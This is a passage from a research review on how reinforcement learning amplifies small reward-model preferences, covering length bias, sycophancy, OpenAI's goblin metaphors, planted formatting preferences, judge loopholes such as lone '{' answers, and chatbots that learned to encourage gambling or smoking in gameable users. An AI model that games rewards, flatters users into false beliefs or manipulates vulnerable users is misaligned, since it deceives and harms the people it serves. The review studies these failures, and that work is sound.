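| | Mismatched pairs | 0.35 | 139 |
| | Balanced | −0.13 | no figure |
| Stack (203 before PPO) | Standard | 0.55 | 257 |
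| | Mismatched pairs | 0.37 | 256 |
| | Uncertain pairs | 0.31 | 244 |
| | Balanced | −0.09 | 148 |
| RLCD (59 before PPO) | Standard | 0.67 | 94 |
| | Balanced | 0.62 | 82 |
| | Uncertain pairs | 0.57 | 97 |
| | Mismatched pairs | 0.43 | 112 |

Answers grew longer in all ten runs where the reward model's scores correlated positively with length, and shorter in the one completed run where the correlation was negative. In a separate experiment, a reward model for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and training on it didn't lengthen answers.

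The growth in answer length didn't follow the correlation. On WebGPT, growth fell by two thirds when the correlation dropped from 0.72 to 0.67, but barely fell further when the correlation dropped to 0.35. On RLCD, the weakest correlation produced the longest answers. The 256-token limit hides any differences among the three longest Stack results. Singhal and colleagues give only one length for each set-up, so chance may explain some of the pattern.

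Correlation also doesn't fully measure the pressure on length, because it ignores the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies. A reward model with a weaker correlation but more widely spread scores could therefore lengthen answers more. Even a perfect correlation doesn't guarantee much longer answers. On WebGPT, the reward based only on length raised the average length from 100 to 118 tokens, short of its target of 156.

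Answers became 27% shorter in the balanced Stack run, but the correlation of −0.09 between length and reward, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance in reward, is probably too weak to explain so large a change. The run is therefore doubtful evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies tiny reward differences. The longest-of-eight figure implies that base answers on Stack had a standard deviation of roughly 32 tokens, so the drop of 55 tokens was about 1.7 standard deviations. By the bell-curve rule, PPO would have had to raise the reward by about 19 standard deviations to produce that drop, which isn't realistic.

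Singhal and colleagues suggest instead that Stack had other features that were easy to learn. If those features tend to occur in shorter answers, PPO could have shortened answers by reinforcing them. The simulated annotators preferred the balanced policy to the standard one in 57% of comparisons, which fits this explanation. The run shows that changing the reward model can reverse the change in length, but it doesn't show that a small length preference caused the reversal.

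### Why reward models learn length so readily

Balancing the RLCD data for length still left the reward model's correlation with length at 0.62. The bias must therefore come partly from something other than a surplus of longer preferred answers.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by following individual training pairs over five passes through the data. For each pair they recorded the reward model's confidence, meaning how much higher it scored the preferred answer than the other. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so the model had learned little about them. When the model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, and this tendency grew with its confidence. In the great majority of its confident mistakes, the preferred answer was the shorter one.

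A likely explanation is that most preferences are hard to predict. A reward model may lack the knowledge to tell which of two technical answers is correct, and the label may be partly random. The model can compare length in every pair, and length predicts the choice a little better than chance. A small set of easy pairs can then teach the model a rule that it applies to all answers. This pattern was clearest in WebGPT, which was also the dataset where non-length features contributed least to the gain in reward.

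Length is also easy for a reward model to represent. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple linear classifier could use a reward model's internal activations to tell long-winded correct answers from concise ones. It did so almost perfectly for four of the five reward models. After they removed a single direction from the activations, the classifier did much worse, and for two of the four it was close to guessing. Length may therefore be easy both for reward models to learn and for policies to change.

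Answers also get longer under training methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without generating new answers during training. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO raised average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD, although the loss function may have contributed. A weak preference for length can therefore produce a large change in behaviour without the repeated sampling and scoring used in reinforcement learning.

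### Copying and lists

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) contains a well-known description of a small preference becoming a large one, but the preference is for copying rather than length. The paper describes a slight preference in the data that "is dramatically amplified by RLHF". The policy summarised Reddit posts, and after training, the longest stretch of text that a summary shared with its post had doubled.

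Length doubled in the same experiment, where preferred summaries had been slightly longer than rejected ones. In a separate experiment with a chat assistant, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%. Lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so the data showed no preference for them.

These results don't show how large the biases were when reinforcement learning began. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the preference data with the trained policy's answers, but didn't report how strongly the reward models favoured copying, length or lists. The WebGPT results show that a reward model can strongly favour a feature that the preference data favours only weakly.

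A very small reward gap could explain the list result. If the assistant's base policy also used lists in 8% of answers, a rise to 50% multiplies the odds of a list by about 11.5. Training used λ = 0.05, so under the formula for the best policy, a constant reward gap of only 0.12 would produce that rise. A reward model with that gap would give a list about a 53% chance of being preferred to an otherwise equal answer. But the real gap could be much larger if training stopped well before reaching the best policy. The runs had 20,000 updates and up to 640,000 scored responses, about fifty times as many as in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, which gave training far more opportunity to exploit a small gap.

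The bias towards lists was at least consistent across reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five reward models from different starting points and averaged their scores, hoping that their errors would cancel. Lists still became common with the averaged score, as they did with three of the five models used alone. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result with a proof that averaging removes independent errors, but that if the models share a bias, training converges to the optimal policy for the biased average.

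Reward can also make outputs shorter. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded a summariser for factual accuracy, its summaries quickly became shorter and included fewer numbers.

### Length bias in current reward models

Newer reward models have a much weaker preference for length when they compare answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tested four recent models and an older one based on DeBERTa, having each score 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table compares these results with correlations across answers to many different prompts on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

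| Reward model | AlpacaEval, same prompt | GSM8K, same prompt | RewardBench 2, all prompts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.47 |

The RewardBench 2 figures are larger, but they are a weaker guide to what training will do. Some prompts call for long answers and also tend to receive high scores, so length correlates with reward across prompts even if it makes no difference among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers that training compares. On AlpacaEval, length accounts for less than 2% of the variance in reward within a prompt for each of the four recent models, compared with about half in the 2023 WebGPT experiment. Better reward models may not explain the whole difference, since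 even the older DeBERTa model has a correlation of only 0.17 on the AlpacaEval answers.

A correction that works across prompts can also fail within them. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that cut the average size of the length correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all prompts. Within prompts, all four recent models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three had stronger correlations than before.

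Some recent reward models already penalise long answers. Fein and colleagues had a language model lengthen correct maths answers from an average of 171 words to 477, and checked how often each reward model still scored them above a wrong answer of ordinary length. The rate fell from 81% to 56% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and by 8 to 14 percentage points for the three Skywork models, but rose from 50% to 84% for the older DeBERTa model. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers' efforts to remove the preference for long answers from their training data.

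The older bias towards length persists in some reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that all the reward models it analysed preferred the longer of two short descriptions in a test of moral judgement. Each extra token added 0.07 to 0.14 to the log-odds of choosing a description. At that rate, ten extra tokens would turn an even choice into a 67–80% preference for the longer description. But the descriptions in the test were almost equal in length, so adjusting for length changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points.

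Lamparth and colleagues recently used Skywork-Llama-8B, a reward model with a weak preference for length, to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.02. Without a length penalty, the average answer grew by about 6% after 600 updates, from 192 to 204 tokens. The 95% interval for the trained policies was 194 to 212 tokens, so even this small increase is uncertain. With a penalty, answers became shorter but other traits changed.

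The bell-curve rule predicts a small increase. With a correlation of 0.13, a gain of three standard deviations in reward would lengthen answers by about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.2 for a correlation of 0.72. But the experiment couldn't have shown much more growth, because training cut answers off at 256 tokens and each run used only about 2,400 responses. A much longer run with a higher token limit would better test whether a weak preference for length eventually causes a large change.

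## Does the reward model favour agreement consistently?

A reward model can favour length in any response, but whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user has said. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. For example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". A sycophantic response says that it does, and a corrective one explains that it doesn't. Some researchers also count flattery and excessive emotional support as sycophancy.

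Reward models don't favour agreement on every prompt. On many prompts they score corrections higher, so the average preference for agreement can be small even when the preferences on individual prompts aren't small. This complicates the usual explanation of sycophancy, which resembles the one for length: raters slightly prefer agreement, the reward model learns this preference, and training amplifies it.

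### What raters prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of responses that raters had compared for helpfulness. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and predicted the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses, so agreeing with a false belief could both help and hurt a response's chances.

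*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how agreeable each response was in about 64,000 comparisons. The comparisons came from crowdworkers (HH-RLHF), visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) and annotators in five countries (Community Alignment). The last column of the table leaves out ties, so it can be compared with the 55.7% preference for longer answers in WebGPT.

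| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Part of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the results differed between datasets: the more agreeable response was preferred 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points less often in Community Alignment.

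### How the preference varies between prompts

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap for agreement separately on each prompt. They took questions from tests of factual knowledge and added either a hint about the answer or a challenge to the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

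Agreement had the higher average score on only about 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

This percentage is uncertain. The two instructions may have produced responses that differed in tone and length, which Shapira and colleagues did not control for, so the reward models may partly have been scoring style. Also, about 22% of the prompts contain a hint that suggests the correct answer, and agreeing with that hint isn't sycophantic. These prompts can't explain the whole result, because the challenges contain no such hint and gave slightly higher rates.

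Chance could also produce some of the apparent variation between prompts. With 64 responses in each group, the standard error of a prompt's reward gap is about 0.18 standard deviations of reward. If the true gap were −0.07 standard deviations on every prompt, slightly favouring correction, the measured gap would still favour agreement on about 35% of them.

The share also depends on the reward model. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions that each model answered correctly when the user suggested nothing. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it at these rates:

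| Reward model | Sided with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% |

A reward model's preference can reverse on the same prompt if the correction is better written. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare persuasive sycophantic responses with truthful ones. It scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, although on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. The reward gap for agreement therefore depends on how well the policy can explain the correction.

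### Selecting responses by reward

Shapira and colleagues checked whether the measured gaps predict behaviour by dividing the prompts into those where agreement scored higher and those where correction scored higher. They then applied best-of-N to a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first group and fell on the second.

This result makes it unlikely that the differences between prompts are due only to chance. If the reward models had the same slight preference for correction on every prompt, sycophancy would have fallen in both groups. Their preferences also held for responses from a model that was not used in the original measurement.

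But best-of-N gives little evidence of how small a reward gap reinforcement learning can detect. It selects responses directly by their reward-model scores, without any training, while reinforcement learning has to pick up the gap from a limited number of noisy updates. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with the user, and agreement raises the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation. Keeping the higher-scoring of two responses raises the rate of agreement from 50% to about 51.4%. With a gap ten times smaller, the rise is about ten times smaller, but researchers could still measure it by testing enough prompts.

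Shapira and colleagues also compared a publicly available model trained with PPO with the supervised model it started from, and found that the PPO model was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This result comes from actual training, but they don't say that the PPO model's developers used any of the three reward models in the experiment, so the comparison can't show that the measured gaps caused the increase.

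### How a minority of prompts can raise the average

Sycophancy can increase overall even if the reward model favours correction on most prompts. Under weak optimisation, the rate of agreement on each prompt changes by roughly p(1−p)δ/λ, where p is now the base policy's rate of agreement on that prompt. Prompts therefore affect the overall change more if they have a large reward gap or if the base policy is undecided.

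If the base policy agreed equally often on every prompt, and the reward model favoured agreement on 35% of prompts and correction on 65%, average agreement would rise if the reward gaps favouring agreement were on average more than 1.9 times as large as those favouring correction.

Differences in the base rate can have the same effect when the gaps are equal. In the example below, the base policy is about equally likely to agree with or correct the user on prompts where the reward model favours agreement, and usually corrects the user on the other prompts. The final row uses the formula for the best policy with λ = 0.04.

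| | Agreement scores higher | Correction scores higher | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts | 35% | 65% | 100% |
| Reward gap for agreement | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.03 |
| Agreement in the base policy | 50% | 5% | 21% |
| Agreement in the best policy | 92% | 0.4% | 33% |

Agreement rises from 21% to 33% even though it lowers the reward on average. It was already rare on the prompts where correction scores higher, so it could not fall much further on them.

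This pattern is plausible because a policy that can't answer a difficult question correctly is more likely to accept the user's suggestion, and a reward model that can't identify the correct answer can't reliably reward the correction. In the experiment on misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model was most likely to prefer sycophantic responses on the hardest ones.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how much a policy's certainty affects its response to a suggested answer. They gave 13 models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Within each model, the resulting shift in log-odds differed by at most a factor of two or three between uncertain and confident answers. The model's initial lead for its own answer varied much more, so suggestions mostly overturned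 uncertain answers.

The same calculation applies to a policy that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart and can only multiply the odds of agreement by the same factor on every prompt. In the example, the expected update still increases agreement, but it is about half as strong as if every prompt rewarded agreement, so detecting it would take about four times as many responses.

The increase would also stop by itself, even without a KL penalty. As the policy agreed more often, it would lose more reward on the prompts where the reward model favours correction. This loss would balance the gain from agreeing on other prompts when agreement reached about 33% overall. If the reward model favoured agreement on every prompt, the rate would keep rising towards 100%.

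### What training does to sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues tracked different kinds of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy is giving a text more praise when the user says they like it.
- Answer sycophancy is changing the answer to a factual question to match the user's suggestion.
- Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author of a poem.

Sharma and colleagues first used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model. Answer and mimicry sycophancy both fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose, but they report no such rise for answer sycophancy. Mimicry sycophancy thus moved in opposite directions under the same reward model. The starting models and prompts differed between the two experiments, and either difference could have changed which responses the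 reward model scored.

Sycophancy was already present when that training began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models gave sycophantic responses 51–92% of the time across models and benchmarks. The next stage, preference training, raised that rate in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the average change was only about 0.3 points.

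These models learned from preferences through DPO or a related method, without a separate reward model, so the results don't directly test reinforcement learning. But they show that a high rate of sycophancy in a finished model is weak evidence of amplification. Small percentage-point changes near the top of the scale can also understate the change in odds. Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0% in the preference stage, which roughly doubled the odds of agreement.

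Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested more directly whether training can detect a steady pressure towards agreement. They used GRPO to train a model with 3 billion parameters, with another language model as the judge. In each of 20 pairs of runs, the judge's instructions prioritised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony in one run and its opposite in the other. They then compared how often the two trained models in each pair agreed with users when they shouldn't have.

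| Updates | Average difference in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 percentage points |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By 250 updates, the difference had the expected sign in all 20 pairs. If each sign were a coin toss, this would happen about once in a million experiments. The difference also kept growing as training continued, as expected if the reward model consistently favours agreement.

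The judge's preference for sycophancy may not have been small, however. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose values that made the judge favour sycophancy, and some of the instructions told it almost explicitly to do so. Those for social harmony, for example, favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. So the experiment shows that training can accumulate a consistent signal, but it doesn't show that the signal was tiny.

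The effect on behaviour was also modest. After 1,000 updates, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% in the runs that emphasised the values, compared with 36.9% in the others, which made the odds about 13% higher. With a neutral judge the rate was 37.9%, so p(1−p) was close to its maximum, which made the trait easy to change.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial model is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28, after users found the model excessively flattering and agreeable.

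*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update, describes it as an attempt to improve the model's default personality. It says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" but gives no figures.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gave a more detailed explanation. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, memory of past conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the user ratings probably contributed, because they can favour agreeable responses.

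OpenAI never said how large the change in reward was in this episode, though people sometimes cite it as a small change in reward that produced a large change in behaviour. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals or the reward gap for agreement under any of them. It said that each change had looked beneficial individually and that it had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", but that phrase describes the expected effect on users, not the size of a reward difference.

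The size of the behavioural change is also unknown, because the two accounts give no rate of sycophancy before or after the update. Results from OpenAI's standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good before the release. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve the release tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI's explanation suggests how a modest change in weights could matter. Suppose the main signal gives agreement a reward gap of −0.1 and user ratings give it a gap of +0.3. If user ratings have 20% of the total weight, the combined gap is −0.02. If they have 30%, it is +0.02. With λ = 0.04, agreement that appears in 30% of the base policy's responses would fall to 21% in the first case and rise to 41% in the second. These numbers are invented, and the real change in weights may have been much larger.

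### Agreement compared with length

Sycophancy is weaker evidence than the usual account suggests that training detects small, consistent reward gaps in general. A small average preference for agreement may combine large preferences for it on some prompts and against it on others. If sycophancy rises, training may have responded to the large gaps on some prompts without detecting a small gap on any. The experiment with paired judges is better evidence, because it shows a consistent push adding up over many noisy updates.

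Most of the results also fit the view that training exploits only traits that are easy to express. Agreement is common before reinforcement learning begins, and it takes little skill because the user has already supplied the answer. It is harder to exploit than length in one respect, because agreeing more raises the reward on some prompts and lowers it on others. This could explain why sycophancy responds less reliably to training than length did in the WebGPT experiment. But the same result is compatible with the view that reinforcement learning detects small reward differences, since the opposing differences partly cancel.

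A better test would be to measure the reward gap between agreement and correction on each prompt, train a policy on the same reward model, and see where agreement changed. If agreement rose on prompts where the reward model slightly favours it and fell where the model slightly favours correction, training would have detected small differences that no single habit could exploit. If it rose everywhere, the policy would have learned an easy general habit of agreeing.

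Some current models seem to have such a habit. Yao and colleagues found that when a user objected to an answer and named an alternative, OLMo-2 and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral gave up their most confident answers almost as readily as their least confident ones. But OLMo-2 already did this after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training, so reinforcement learning can't be the original source of its habit.

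## Does training also exploit rarer and narrower preferences?

Every response has a length, and models often agree with users before reinforcement learning begins. Other traits are much rarer, and some earn reward only with particular users or prompts. The evidence on whether training amplifies these too comes from a well-documented accident at OpenAI and from experiments in which researchers planted a preference and measured how far it spread.

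### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they clustered in a setting called the Nerdy personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful, nerdy mentor. The setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as any other response.

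The prompt could explain some of this difference. To see whether training contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with either word higher.

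That signal applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to other prompts too. As mentions increased with the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. A policy that adjusts a single tendency on every prompt would behave this way.

Later training reinforced the habit. OpenAI reuses some of its models' responses as fine-tuning data, and it found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

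The case shows that training can amplify a preference for a rare word, but not that the preference was small. OpenAI says it unknowingly gave "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors. The 76.2% figure measures how often the reward favoured them, not by how much, and OpenAI doesn't report the gap in reward units. In the formula for the best policy, a 175% rise in a rare word requires a reward gap about equal to λ, but OpenAI doesn't report λ either.

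The growth in goblin mentions in ChatGPT also has several causes. At the rates above, Nerdy responses alone tripled the total, so the ChatGPT figures combine the effects of training and the prompt. The increase across model generations reflects reused responses as well as reinforcement learning. Responses that mention goblins may also have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways.

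Other overused words may have a similar origin. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, concludes that model architecture, tokenization and training data don't explain ChatGPT's overuse of words such as "delve" and "meticulous", and that the pattern is consistent with an origin in RLHF. A later study of a Llama model linked word overuse to RLHF more directly.

### Planting a rare error

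Researchers who plant a preference know exactly what they added to the data, but they still have to measure how strongly the reward model learns it, because a tiny amount of data can create a large reward gap.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained a small model to complete Sudoku grids. Its reward model learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid. The researchers labelled 500 invalid grids, or 0.05% of the total, as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The reward model classified 99.3% of test grids correctly, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried.

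After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct reference completions. Fewer than 15% of its grids were valid, while a model trained only to imitate examples succeeded 74.7% of the time.

So an error can be very rare in the preference data and still dominate the policy's behaviour. But the reward gap was close to the maximum, because an invalid grid ending in 7 scored like a valid one. The policy could also earn that reward by writing a single digit instead of solving the puzzle.

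Pang and colleagues also found rare preferences that nobody had planted. They trained a model to translate Chinese into English, rewarding each token based on how likely experts were to consider it error-free. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free, and during training ellipses spread to more than three quarters of translations. In another run, the translation model began to use "conduct" in nonsensical places, as in "have been able to conduct the evidence". That word made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the reward model's data, and about 95% of its uses had no marked error. In a further run, the translation model used "in accordance with" unusually often.

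Training can therefore find a preference for a rare word, but different runs amplified different words. The reward models may have contained many such preferences, with each run exploiting only a few. The method also made these preferences easier to find than in ordinary RLHF, because it scored each token separately. Ordinary RLHF gives the whole response a single score, which mixes the effect of one word with everything else.

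In another translation experiment, repetitive and normal translations of long passages received almost the same reward. Translations in which more than 40% of three-word sequences were repeats averaged 42.7, against 42.3 for those with less than 20%. Repetition increased during training, which seems to have amplified this tiny gap, but the policy may instead have drifted towards repetition because the reward did not penalize it.

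### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted preferences in a more typical RLHF pipeline. They removed all responses with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs that differed only in this formatting, with the formatted version preferred. Adding list pairs as 0.14% of the data raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. Adding bold pairs as 0.70% of the data raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

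The researchers then used a reward model with both planted preferences to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared PPO with offline DPO, which uses responses from the starting model, and iterative DPO, which collects new responses as the policy changes.

| | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs, relative to the original data | 0.70% | 1.40% |
| Reward model prefers the formatted version | 83% | 80% |
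| Share of answers before training | 0.37% | 27% |
| After offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| After PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| After iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

A low base rate didn't prevent PPO from amplifying bold text. Bold text was more than 70 times rarer than lists at the start, but the frequency of both rose by roughly 20 percentage points. The odds of bold text rose by a factor of about 79, and the odds of a list by a factor of 2.4.

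The methods also differ most on bold text, the rarer trait. PPO produced about five times as much of it as offline DPO, but almost the same share of lists. This fits the idea that a rare trait spreads slowly at first and then faster. PPO keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, so it can build on an early increase, while offline DPO has only the few bold responses that the starting model produced.

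The reward gaps may still have differed, because the 83% and 80% figures measure how often the reward model preferred the formatting, not how much extra reward it gave. Zhang and colleagues planted twice as many list pairs as bold pairs because the preference for bold text otherwise tended to dominate.

It is also unclear how much of the policy's increase came from the planted pairs, although this small amount of data clearly changed the reward model. Two public models trained from the same starting model without these pairs used bold text in 41.5% and 7.9% of their answers. In a separate experiment with a different starting model, using the reward model without planted pairs also increased both kinds of formatting.

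Few studies measure a planted or suspected bias in reward units. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports such a measurement for a reward model that favoured the word "AI". A language model wrote similar responses to 1,000 prompts with and without the word. Responses with "AI" scored 5.84 on average, compared with 5.23 for those without it, and scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. If the differences within pairs follow a bell curve, the average gap of 0.61 is about three quarters of their standard deviation. A preference for one word can therefore produce a substantial difference in the reward that training responds to.

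### When a behaviour is too rare to find

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how common a behaviour must be before training exploits it. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a second language model judging whether each answer matched the reference solution. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

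For each loophole, the researchers calculated its exposure, meaning the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

Here N is the number of responses per step (256 in these runs), p is the loophole's base rate, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. The base rate was varied by adding 14 loopholes to the policy's fine-tuning data, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples.

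Policies exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first loophole they exploited had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. Policies exploited no loophole with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs. The number of steps before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

The loopholes were used far less often without the added examples. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model used any of them, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted all 19. The three control runs without added examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

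A longer run might have found them. The policy had produced between 234 and 804 rewarded examples of a loophole before that loophole began to spread rapidly. At the original model's rate, producing 234 examples would take about 2.2 million responses, 28 times as many as each run used. The real number could be lower, since each reward makes the loophole slightly more common, or higher, since the 19 responses belonged to several different loopholes and judges wouldn't accept them all.

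These loopholes were rare, but their reward gaps were often large. One judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original model solved only about 17% of the hard problems. Training would need many more examples to detect a small gap. On the easy problems, which the original model solved about 76% of the time, the same loophole would have earned less than an honest attempt. This may help explain why Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. They also point out that GRPO gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when few others in its group earn a reward.

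Exposure predicts which loophole training exploits first, but not always which one the policy ends up using more. In three of four runs with only two added loopholes, the rarer loophole, which the judge accepted more often, later overtook the more common one. The rarer loophole had started with an exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the policy used the common loophole in most responses, it gained little by using it more but could still gain by switching. A rare trait can therefore spread later even if training favors a more common one at first, as long as the policy keeps sampling it.

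How much training exploits a preference may depend on the policy's ability to satisfy it, as well as on rarity. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted preferences for certain words, a particular tone, self-praise and a rigid format. On one dataset, the policy exploited the format preference much less than the others. When the researchers asked the model for that format, it succeeded in only 66% of 300 attempts, well below its success rate for the other traits. They suggest that the policy needed more training to learn the format, which is plausible, but one dataset isn't enough to establish it.

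### Preferences that apply to few users

A trait can also be hard to find because it earns reward on only a few prompts. Suppose it appears in 10% of responses and raises the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation on every prompt. The difference in average reward between responses with and without the trait then reaches twice its standard error after about 4,400 responses. If the trait helps on only 2% of prompts, the average difference is 50 times smaller, and a policy that applies one tendency everywhere would need about 11 million responses to reach the same threshold. A policy that recognises the relevant prompts would need about 220,000.

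Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied such a case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by a language model. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling or smoking. Some users, whom the researchers call gameable, gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Other users didn't reward such responses.

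The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users even when they made up only 2% of the population, while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had almost never done this, so training reinforced a behaviour that was rare at first and earned reward with only a few users.

The chatbot could usually identify gameable users from notes that described them as gullible or dependent on its advice. In further experiments, where half of the users were gameable, the researchers changed these cues:

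- When the only difference was the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original descriptions.
- When the user's message gave only subtle clues, the chatbot struggled to tell users apart in a single exchange, but had no trouble with two.
- When the opening messages were identical, the chatbot had to learn from the user's replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

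So reinforcement learning can find a preference that applies to few prompts, even if the cue is arbitrary. A general habit of encouraging harm can't explain the result, because most users didn't reward that encouragement.

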